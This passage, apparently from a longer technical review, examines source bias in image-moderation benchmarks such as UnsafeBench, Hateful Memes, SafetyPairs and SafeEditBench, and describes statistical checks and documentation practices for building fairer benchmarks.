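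Both sources include safe and unsafe images, so flagging every generated image and no web images would be right only 54% of the time over the whole benchmark. Individual categories are less balanced. In the health category, 53% of generated images are unsafe, compared with 21% of web images. The same rule would give an F1 of 0.60 on that category, better than all four systems tested on it, including LLaVA (0.58) and GPT-4V (0.49). A good score on health images would therefore be weak evidence that a system can apply the policy.

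#### Paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues sorted the misclassified images into groups of similar pictures. Painting-style images of nudity or violence and grids of small pictures stood out among the generated ones. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took 40 unsafe web images that NudeNet and LAION's classifier, or Q16, had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each as an oil painting at six strengths and also made grid versions in three sizes.

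They then removed the images whose content had changed, which left 17 originals with nine variants each. The classifiers generally recognised fewer variants as the painted style became stronger or the grid larger. This is better evidence than the comparison between LAION-5B and Lexica, because the content stayed the same. But since the classifiers had classified every original correctly, their accuracy on the variants could only stay the same or fall. Seventeen originals are also too few to show how much of the difference between the sources is due to these two features.

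#### Training on one benchmark and testing on others

Qu and colleagues also trained models on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the remaining 20% and on other datasets. The table shows F1 on the held-out 20% and on the two outside datasets that include safe images. SMID contains pictures that people rated as morally good or bad, and the MultiHeaded set contains the 800 generated images that the MultiHeaded classifier was trained on.

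| Model | UnsafeBench, held-out part | SMID | MultiHeaded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on CLIP vectors, trained on UnsafeBench | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned on UnsafeBench | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4V, no extra training | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The small classifier scored 14 points higher than GPT-4V on UnsafeBench but 17 points lower on SMID. It may have learned features specific to UnsafeBench's sources, but the two datasets also label images differently. SMID's labels are based on moral ratings and UnsafeBench's on DALL·E's content policy, and a morally bad image doesn't necessarily break that policy.

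Qu and colleagues also report averages over five outside datasets, where the fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.84 and GPT-4V 0.83. Three of the five appear to contain only violations, so a system that flagged everything would score 1.00 on those three. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can tell safe images from unsafe ones.

#### Newer systems

The VLMs in UnsafeBench date from 2023, and current ones may handle generated images quite differently. Readers can't sort RuleSafe-VL's published scores or the released SafeAtlas-VL images by source.

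*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested three moderation systems on generated images that people had labelled. ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, did worst, catching only 37.2% of the harmful images. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.79, so it would give a random harmful image a higher risk score than a random harmless one 79% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more harmful images but also flag more harmless ones.

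The paper suggests that the systems struggled partly because they had probably been trained mainly on photographs. Testing this would require the systems' results on comparable photographs. Their detection of stereotypes was close to random at every threshold, but this could equally be because their makers never trained them to treat stereotypes as harmful.

### Hateful Memes and memes from Pinterest

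Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, with its Getty pictures and matched harmless versions, addresses a different shortcut: judging a meme by its text or its picture alone. Its 10,000 memes are of five kinds, which *MARMOT* (2021) lists:

- memes that are hateful only through the combination of text and picture
- memes whose text or picture is already hateful
- harmless versions with a new picture
- harmless versions with new text
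- unrelated harmless memes.

The published data don't show which memes are of which kind, so nobody can score a system on the first kind alone.

The matched versions may have introduced another shortcut. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winner of Facebook's competition exploited a simple statistical bias from the way the dataset was made. The design suggests how this could happen. If a hateful meme has two harmless versions, one that keeps its text and one that keeps its picture, it is the only one of the three that shares its text with one meme and its picture with another. A system could find it by comparing the memes with each other, without understanding any of them.

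Kirk and colleagues also tested whether models trained on Hateful Memes would work on memes posted online. In March and April 2021, they searched Pinterest with words such as "sexist" and "offensive" for hateful memes, and "wholesome" and "food" for harmless ones. They collected 2,840 memes and labelled each one hateful or harmless according to the search word that found it. For the comparison, they drew a sample of 540 memes, 37% of them labelled hateful, to match the size and hateful share of a set of Facebook memes.

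The memes from the two sources looked different. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were just text and 7% were screenshots, while Facebook's set contained only traditional memes with words over a picture. Faces appeared in about 72% of the Facebook memes, but in 52% of the hateful and 39% of the harmless Pinterest memes. Facebook also supplied the text of each meme separately, whereas software had to read the text from the Pinterest images.

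Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of extracting the text with software by testing the models on the Facebook memes twice, first with the supplied text and then with the extracted text. The table shows F1 scores. The last row gives the score for a system that flags every meme, calculated from the share of hateful memes.

| Model | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, extracted text | Pinterest, extracted text |
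|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (text and image) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| MMBT-Grid (text and image) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Concat BERT (text and image) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Image-Grid (image only) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, trained on Facebook memes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CLIP, no training on memes | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Flagging every meme | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

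Late Fusion lost 12 points, about 3 from replacing the supplied text with extracted text and 9 from switching from Facebook to Pinterest memes. Text BERT lost 9 points from the change of text and nothing more from the switch to Pinterest. Kirk and colleagues write that all three models that combine text and image did worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes with extracted text, but their figures show a small rise for MMBT-Grid. With only about 200 hateful memes in each sample, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

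CLIP performed best on both platforms and did no worse on Pinterest than on Facebook. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to its broad training on web images. Flagging every meme would have beaten the other models even on Facebook's own set, so the study is a better guide to the models of 2021 than to current VLMs.

The search-word labels explain some of the drop. Kirk and colleagues checked 100 Pinterest memes by hand and found that 40 of the 50 labelled hateful were actually hateful, as were 3 of the 50 labelled harmless. Late Fusion would get its F1 of 0.47 on Facebook if it caught 39% of hateful memes and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. If it did as well on Pinterest, label errors at the rates found in the hand check would lower its measured F1 to about 0.42, which accounts for 5 of the 9 points lost. The 39% and 15% are assumed, and other rates that fit the Facebook score would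 make the labels' share of the drop smaller or larger.

Label errors don't explain why CLIP held up on the same memes. The type of hate may have mattered, though. Pinterest blocked searches for "racist" memes, so the hateful sample leaned towards sexism, while the most common phrases in Facebook's hateful memes included "black people" and "white people". A model's performance could differ on the Pinterest memes just because it recognises sexism better or worse than racism.

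### Other reasons for a drop

Images from a new source may follow different labelling rules, contain a different mix of harms, or be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model relied on features of the old source. In the ImageNet replication, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of a 12-point drop to less clear pictures. The studies in this section differ in which of these factors they control for.

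| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros: cars from five datasets | Type of object | Car models, camera angles, processing |
| Qu and colleagues: LAION-5B and Lexica | Labellers, definitions, search words | Share of unsafe images, content, difficulty |
| Qu and colleagues: repainted images | Content and label | Side effects of the repainting |
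| Kirk and colleagues: supplied and extracted text | Memes and labels | Nothing apart from the text |
| Kirk and colleagues: Facebook and Pinterest | Sample size, share labelled hateful, text software | Labelling method, type of hate, format |

F1 scores in UnsafeBench are hard to compare across sources because the share of unsafe images differs. In the hate category, 22% of the web images are unsafe, compared with 10% of the generated ones. GPT-4V's F1 there was 0.56 on web images and 0.25 on generated ones. Over both sources together, it flagged 86% of the hateful images and 43% of the harmless ones. If those rates held on each source, its F1 would be 0.50 on web images and 0.30 on generated ones, so the difference in prevalence alone could explain about two thirds of the gap.

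Q16 shows the same pattern across categories. Its F1 was lower on generated images than on web images in all four categories where a smaller share of the generated images were violations, and higher in four of the five where a larger share were. The exception was violence, where both Q16 and GPT-4V scored lower on generated images, so prevalence can't explain either drop.

Differences in difficulty between test sets can also make a model seem to carry over better than it does. When Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on ImageNet to find pictures with people, it had an average precision of 21% on ImageNet and 34% on five other datasets. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures it should find above the rest.) The score was higher on the other datasets because some of their test sets were easier.

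A fairer comparison tests several models on the same images. On Caltech-101's pictures of cars, a classifier trained on Caltech-101 had an average precision of 97%, while classifiers trained on the five other datasets averaged 39%. But the model trained on the same source doesn't always do best. On PASCAL VOC, a classifier trained on PASCAL's own images scored 35% and one trained on ImageNet scored 36%.

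The same reasoning applies to UnsafeBench's sexual images. Stable Diffusion's filter scored 11 points lower on generated images than on web images, while MultiHeaded scored 12 points higher and LLaVA 19 points higher. If the generated images were simply harder, all three scores should have fallen. The lower share of violations among the generated images could explain at most 6 of the 11 points the filter lost, whatever its recall and false positive rate. The systems must therefore respond differently to the two kinds of image.

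Some of those differences may still be disagreements about what counts as unsafe. Qu and colleagues counted painted nudity as unsafe but called it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. Several of them had also developed MultiHeaded, so its training labels may also count painted nudity as unsafe. A classifier that labels a nude painting safe is wrong under their definitions but would be right on a platform that permits nudity in art.

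## How can source bias be detected and reduced?

Most checks for source bias need only a record of where each case came from. Several can be done in a spreadsheet, so benchmark makers can run them before publication. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, and are followed by ways to design a benchmark with less source bias.

### Counting images by source

The easiest check is to count each source's images before and after every filter. In this invented example, the pool starts with equal numbers of phone and stock photographs.

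| Source (invented figures) | Candidates | After quality filter | After relevance filter | After labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photographs | 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Stock photographs | 10,000 | 9,500 | 950 | 700 |

The share of phone photographs falls from 50% to 30%, entirely because of the quality filter, which keeps 40% of phone photographs and 95% of stock photographs. The later steps treat both sources almost alike. Someone who saw only the first and last columns couldn't tell which filter to fix.

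An average removal rate can hide a large loss from one source. Cho and colleagues audited multi-image questions and found that 24% could be answered from a single image or the text alone. For questions from MaRVL, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs, the figure was 56%, so removing such questions would eliminate more than half of the items from that source.

Counting images by source doesn't show whether the rejected images were harmful, or whether losing them changed any system's score. The counts also depend on how narrowly a benchmark's makers define a source. SafeAtlas-VL treats stills from streaming series and photographs from social networks as one source, so a filter could remove most of the photographs without making that source's count look unusual.

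### Comparing scores by source

The next check is to calculate a system's scores separately for each source. The number of cases limits what these scores can show. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n cases is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

An accuracy of 80% on 40 cases has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so the true figure could be from 68% to 92%. If the same system scores 65% on 40 cases from another source, the difference could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points takes about 250 cases per source.

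Recall needs even more cases, because only the violations count towards it. If ten of the 40 cases are violations and the system catches eight, its recall is 80% ± 25 points. The formula also fails when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. For a system with no errors on 40 cases, it gives an interval of zero width, although the true error rate could be as high as 9%. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, handle this correctly, but none of them accounts for wrong labels.

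Scores by source can also help show whether a model benefited from having selected some of the cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Gui (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to pre-screen images for an image-editing benchmark, then tested Claude and three other models on it. The benchmark tests whether models can identify which other parts of a picture must change when someone edits its text, such as a price after a change in the discount, and doesn't cover moderation. Claude found 59% of these parts in the pre-screened cases and about 68% in cases from other sources. Gui concludes that this result provides no evidence of bias from pre-screening.

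Claude's lower score doesn't rule out bias, however, because the pre-screened cases may be harder for every model. If the other models scored 20 points lower on these cases, Claude's 9-point drop would be a relative advantage. It is therefore more useful to check whether the selecting model ranks higher against other models on the cases it selected than on the rest.

### Guessing the label from the source

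If a benchmark's sources contain different shares of violations, a program can guess labels by giving each case the more common label in its source, without looking at any image.

| Source (invented figures) | Unsafe | Safe | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes | 240 | 60 | Unsafe | 240 |
| Stock photographs | 40 | 360 | Safe | 360 |
| Generated images | 180 | 120 | Unsafe | 180 |
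| Total | 460 | 540 | | 780 |

This program is right 78% of the time, against 54% for one that calls every case safe. The 24-point difference measures how much the source helps predict the label. An accuracy of 80% on this benchmark would therefore be very little evidence that a system can judge images.

When many sources are small, guessing each case's label from its source looks more accurate than it is, because the best guess for a source with only one case is always that case's label. The benchmark's makers can avoid this by choosing the best guess for each source on half of the cases and counting correct guesses on the other half.

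A real system has to infer an image's source from the image itself. Benchmark makers can test how easy that is by training a small classifier on features that have nothing to do with harm, such as image dimensions, file format, compression and average colour. If the classifier predicts the labels well, the shortcut is available to any system trained on similar data, though this doesn't show that a particular system uses it. A weak result doesn't rule out source bias either, because a large network may pick up clues that the small classifier wasn't given.

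### Leaving out one source at a time

Benchmark makers can check how much a result depends on one source by removing that source's images and recalculating the scores. For example, if a hypothetical benchmark has 500 web photographs, 300 memes and 200 generated images, they can remove the memes and recalculate the scores on the remaining 700 images.

| Cases used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
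| Web photographs only | 90% | 84% |
| Memes only | 60% | 75% |
| Generated images only | 80% | 78% |
| All 1,000 cases | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| All except web photographs | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| All except memes | 87.1% | 82.3% |
| All except generated images | 78.8% | 80.6% |

Model B leads on the full benchmark only because of the memes, and without them model A is almost five points ahead. Both rankings are valid. A platform full of memes should prefer B, but a site for holiday photographs that looked only at the overall score would choose B when it should prefer A.

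Recalculating the results without one source takes almost no computation once the scores exist. Retraining a system without one source and then testing it on that source takes more, but shows whether what the system learned from the other sources applies to the omitted one. If performance drops, the makers still have to check whether the omitted source is harder or follows different labelling rules. Neither method gives any information about a source that was never in the pool.

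### Reviewing rejected images

All the checks so far use images that passed the filters. To find out what the filters wrongly removed, people have to look at a sample of the rejected images.

Suppose the filters rejected 950,000 images and kept 50,000, of which 10,000 are violations. Reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 rejected images and find six violations. That rate of 0.6% implies about 5,700 violations among all the rejected images, so the filters lost about 36% of the violations in the pool. With only six violations in the sample, the true share could be from about 21% to 55%. Six violations are also too few to show which kinds of harm the filters tend to lose. To find out, reviewers would need to label more rejected images from each source, and more that the filters only narrowly rejected.

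Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, included rejected images when they validated their filter. Their benchmark tests automatic metrics of how well a generated picture matches its prompt, not moderation. Two VLMs rated each picture against its description from 1 to 10, and the filter kept a pair of pictures only if both models gave both pictures at least 8. One trained person then rated 900 pictures on the same scale, half of them accepted by the filter and half rejected. The person and the filter disagreed on 127 of them (14.1%).

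The 14.1% may differ from the filter's error rate on the whole pool, where accepted and rejected pictures need not be equally common. It also combines disagreements over accepted pictures with disagreements over rejected ones. If all 127 were among the 450 rejected pictures, the filter would have wrongly rejected 28% of them. If all were among the accepted pictures, it would have wrongly rejected none. A report should give a separate rate for each group.

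Reviewers of a moderation benchmark should also label rejected images by the content policy instead of the filter's own rule. It made sense for Roy and colleagues to use the software's scale, because they wanted to know whether the software applied it as a person would. But a reviewer who checked a sharpness filter by its own rule would count a blurred video still of an assault as a correct rejection because it is blurred.

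Some disagreement between an automated filter and human reviewers is unavoidable, because reviewers also disagree with each other. Cho and colleagues had two people label 1,000 questions, sampled to include every type of verdict from their automated audit. The reviewers' answers matched the audit 82.6% of the time, and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 82.3% of the questions. Using a second reviewer helps distinguish a bad filter from a question on which people disagree.

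### Taking both labels from the same source

The most direct remedy for the source shortcut is to take equal numbers of safe and unsafe images from each source. This can mean discarding many cases. In the invented benchmark of memes, stock photographs and generated images, the makers could match 60 unsafe memes with 60 safe ones, 40 unsafe stock photographs with 40 safe ones, and 120 unsafe generated images with 120 safe ones, which would leave 440 of the 1,000 cases. They could keep more cases by collecting more safe memes and unsafe stock photographs, although stock agencies sell few unsafe images.

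Two images from the same source can still differ in ways that reveal the label. On a news site, most of the violent images might be video stills and most of the harmless ones studio portraits. Roy and colleagues tested for a difference in visual quality. They made the correct and the incorrect picture in each pair with the same three generators, then scored both with two automatic quality measures. The averages were almost identical (76.34 and 76.21 on one scale, 4.93 and 4.91 on the other), so if a metric scored the incorrect pictures higher, better quality was probably not the reason. Developers of a moderation benchmark could compare the safe and unsafe images from each source in the same way.

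### Weighting the cases to match a target

Benchmark makers can also keep an uneven mix of sources and correct the score afterwards. They first have to state a target population, such as all images posted on a platform in one month. Each case then gets the weight

weight = source's share of the target ÷ source's share of the benchmark

The first section's invented benchmark had 400 web photographs and 800 generated images. For a platform where 5% of images are generated, each photograph gets a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.333 = 2.85 and each generated image a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.667 = 0.075. With these weights, the model's measured error rate falls from 20% to about 11%.

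Weighting makes the result less precise. The weighted score depends almost entirely on the 400 photographs, and its interval is about ±2.8 points. A common measure of this loss is the effective number of cases, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 440, compared with 1,200 actual cases.

If the sources also differ in prevalence, the makers need separate weights for the violations and the permitted images from each source. Weighting corrects only the proportions. It assumes that the benchmark's photographs are as difficult as the platform's, which is wrong if a filter removed the dark and blurred ones. For example, Gemini's results on the flagged Bluesky posts gave far too low an estimate of its precision on the platform, even at the right prevalence. Weighting also can't make up for a source that has no cases.

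### Sampling real traffic

A random sample of real posts needs no such correction, because its mix of sources, subjects and image quality matches the platform's at the time of collection. However, it takes a lot of labelling when unsafe posts are rare. At the 2.7% prevalence found on Bluesky, collecting 300 unsafe posts requires labelling about 11,100 posts. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every post, that takes them about 185 hours combined.

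With 300 unsafe posts, a recall of 80% would have a confidence interval of about ±4.5 points. That is precise enough for an overall figure, but a kind of harm that makes up 1% of violations would contribute only about three posts.

Benchmark makers can get more violations from the same amount of labelling by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, as long as they record every post's chance of selection. The figures in this example are invented:

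- Several cheap detectors run on 100,000 random posts, and at least one of them flags 5,000.
- People label 1,000 of the flagged posts and find 400 violations. Each labelled post stands for five, so there are about 2,000 violations among the flagged posts.
- People also label 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged posts and find 14 violations. Each of these stands for 47.5 posts, which adds about 665 violations.

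An estimated 2,665 in 100,000 posts are violations, or 2.7%. The makers labelled 3,000 posts and found 414 violations, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 80. The detectors missed only 14 of the 414, but those 14 represent a quarter of the estimated total, and each one changes a system's estimated recall by 1.8 points. Leaving out the unflagged posts would reduce the labelling by two thirds, but the makers would then learn nothing about harms that all the detectors miss.

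### Editing one image into a pair

A benchmark can also control the content of its images, not only their mix, by using counterfactual pairs. The two images in a pair are nearly identical and differ only in the feature that decides the safety label. They share a background, lighting and subject, so a system can't use these to tell them apart. Because such pairs are hard to find, benchmark makers now produce them with image editors.

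#### SafetyPairs

*SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,510 image pairs. The pairs were made from unsafe images in LlavaGuard, a dataset that combines images with written policies and explanations of why an image is unsafe.

- A VLM described the unsafe image, and GPT-4o used the description, the policy and the explanation to write a short instruction for removing the unsafe feature.
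- FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, carried out each instruction four times with different random starting points.
- A language model wrote about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o answered them from the edited image, and one wrong answer was enough to reject the edit. In one case, the editor had needlessly altered a flag.
- If all four edits failed, GPT-4o wrote a new instruction, up to three in all.
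- The researchers reviewed the edits that passed.

The questions were about concrete details, never about whether the image was safe, because judging safety is the skill the benchmark tests. The automated check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about one edit in five passed both checks.

Helbling and colleagues then gave eight VLMs one image at a time, along with its policy, and compared the results with those on a balanced selection from LlavaGuard. In the table, "LG" means LlavaGuard and "SP" means SafetyPairs. The false positive rates are derived from the published accuracy and recall.

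| Model | Accuracy, LG | Accuracy, SP | Recall, LG | Recall, SP | False positive rate, LG | False positive rate, SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 67.3% | 67.1% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
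| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9% | 64.3% | 46.8% | 37.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66.9% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 6.6% | 5.1% |

Accuracy fell for every model, by 0.2 to 5.0 points. Helbling and colleagues describe a consistent drop of about five points, but the average is 3.3. They attribute the difficulty partly to how similar the paired images are. They found that LLaVA-1.5 made more errors on pairs whose CLIP vectors were closer together.

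The derived rates suggest another cause. Every model's recall on the unsafe images, which are unedited originals, was 6 to 11 points lower in SafetyPairs than in LlavaGuard, but only GPT-4o flagged noticeably more safe images. The models saw each image separately, so an edited version can't have made the original harder to classify. The unsafe images in SafetyPairs must therefore be harder on average than those in LlavaGuard. The editing step probably favours images with a small unsafe detail, because an editor can easily remove a small knife or an insulting gesture but not a scene full of gore.

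Pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both images right. A system that gives the two images the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate imply that it got between 26% and 39% of the pairs right. The most common error across the models was to call both images safe.

#### SafeEditBench

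In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also started from LlavaGuard, using its test images. They edited unsafe images with Nano Banana, Google's image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. They describe the resulting benchmark, SafeEditBench, as having 128 images with safe counterparts, but elsewhere they mention 62 pairs. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/118, which fits neither number and suggests that the scores cover 59 pairs.

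Gemini wrote five policies, and people labelled every image under each one. Every image is safe under L1, while L5 prohibits even a kiss. The labelling would reveal an edit that failed to remove the violation, but Piao and colleagues do not describe a separate check that the rest of the image stayed the same. The table shows accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other policies.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
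|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0% | 14.7% | 27.5% | 68.0% | 73.4% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2% | 16.7% | 31.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.4% | 0% |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on LlavaGuard | 44.1% | 20.3% | 35.2% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited images | 54.2% | 23.1% | 35.9% | 72.6% | 66.2% |

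GLM-4V has the highest score in the table on L5, the strictest policy, but its 0% on L1 means that it flagged every image there. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 74%, slightly more than GLM-4V achieved. Llama Guard, by contrast, seems to have flagged almost nothing. Some of the differences are also tiny. For example, LlavaGuard-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B on L1 comes from two images.

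Changing the policy makes it harder for a system to score well by treating every edited image as safe and every original as unsafe. Under L1, all the originals are safe, so this shortcut would be right only half the time. Under L5, more than half of all images are unsafe, so some edited images must be unsafe too.

### Do edits leave traces?

An image editor may leave faint patterns or unnaturally smooth surfaces that a network can detect. In SafetyPairs, every edited image is safe and every original is unsafe, so a perfect detector of edits would score 100%.

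Helbling and colleagues only edited unsafe images into safe ones, which they found gave more realistic results than the reverse. Piao and colleagues also edited only in this direction. They wanted to edit both ways, but their image editor, Nano Banana, refuses to produce explicit harmful content.

Neither paper reports a direct test for traces of editing, but Helbling and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, with and without edited versions of the unsafe images, and tested them on other, unedited LlavaGuard images. Adding the edited images improved the results, which should not have happened if the classifiers had learned only to recognise edits.

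The evidence from SafeEditBench is weaker. Piao and colleagues' model, SafeGuard-VL, scored higher under all five policies when they trained it on edited images. But the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the model could have improved by learning what an edited image looks like. A test on unedited images would help to check this.

A better test would be to make harmless edits to the unsafe images, such as changing the colour of a wall and leaving the knife alone, so that both images in a pair have been through the same software. If a system's recall is 80% on the original unsafe images and 79% after the harmless edits, editing traces hardly matter. If it drops to 60%, the system is treating editing as a sign of safety, which partly explains its good results on the edited safe images. The test requires an editor that accepts unsafe images, which is easier to arrange if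 researchers run the editor on their own computers, as Helbling and colleagues did.

### Do pairs inherit the pool's gaps?

Pairs made by removing things from existing images can't fill gaps in the source collection. If LlavaGuard has no pictures of a new hate symbol, pairs made from its images won't either. SafetyPairs and SafeEditBench both start from LlavaGuard, so similar results on the two are not independent confirmation.

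Editing also creates gaps. Some images are harmful because of facts that no edit can change, such as whether the person shown agreed to publication or whether a beating was real. Others would need so many changes that the safe version would no longer resemble the original. The lower recall on SafetyPairs suggests that losing such images has already affected the scores.

The safe half has the reverse problem, because it consists entirely of images that were violations before editing and includes none of the ordinary family photographs that make up most real traffic. Pairs are therefore good for finding which details affect a system's decisions, but a benchmark also needs unedited images and a random sample to show how often those details matter.

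### What the documentation should state

Many of the open questions about SafeAtlas-VL, RuleSafe-VL and other benchmarks come from missing records. Benchmark makers usually have this information while they work, and publishing it costs little. A benchmark's documentation should state:

- **The target:** which platform, period and kinds of post the benchmark is meant to represent, or that it represents none.
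- **The pool:** every source with its collection dates, search terms or prompts, sampling rule, and number of candidates. For generated and edited images, this includes the name and version of the software.
- **The filters, in order:** the exact rule and threshold of each, the version of any model it uses, and the number of images from each source before and after it.
- **The rejected images:** how many people reviewed, how they drew the sample, and how many violations they found.
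- **The labels:** the version of the policy, who or what applied it, the number of disputed cases, and what happened to them.
- **The models involved:** every model that found, filtered, edited or labelled images, so that readers can tell when a tested system or a close relative helped to build the test.
- **The known gaps:** images that the law, privacy rules or the filters kept out.
- **Each final case:** its source, label and harm category, its chance of selection if known, and the identity of its twin if it belongs to a pair.

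The entry for a single filter can be short. For the invented pool at the start of this section, it could read, "The quality filter removed images with a shorter side under 512 pixels. It kept 4,000 of 10,000 phone photographs and 9,500 of 10,000 stock photographs. Two people labelled 500 rejected phone photographs and found nine violations."

Benchmark makers who can't release the images can still publish the records for each case. If the exact source would identify the person who posted an image, the makers can give a broader description, such as "public post, photo-sharing site, 2025", that still lets others calculate scores by source.
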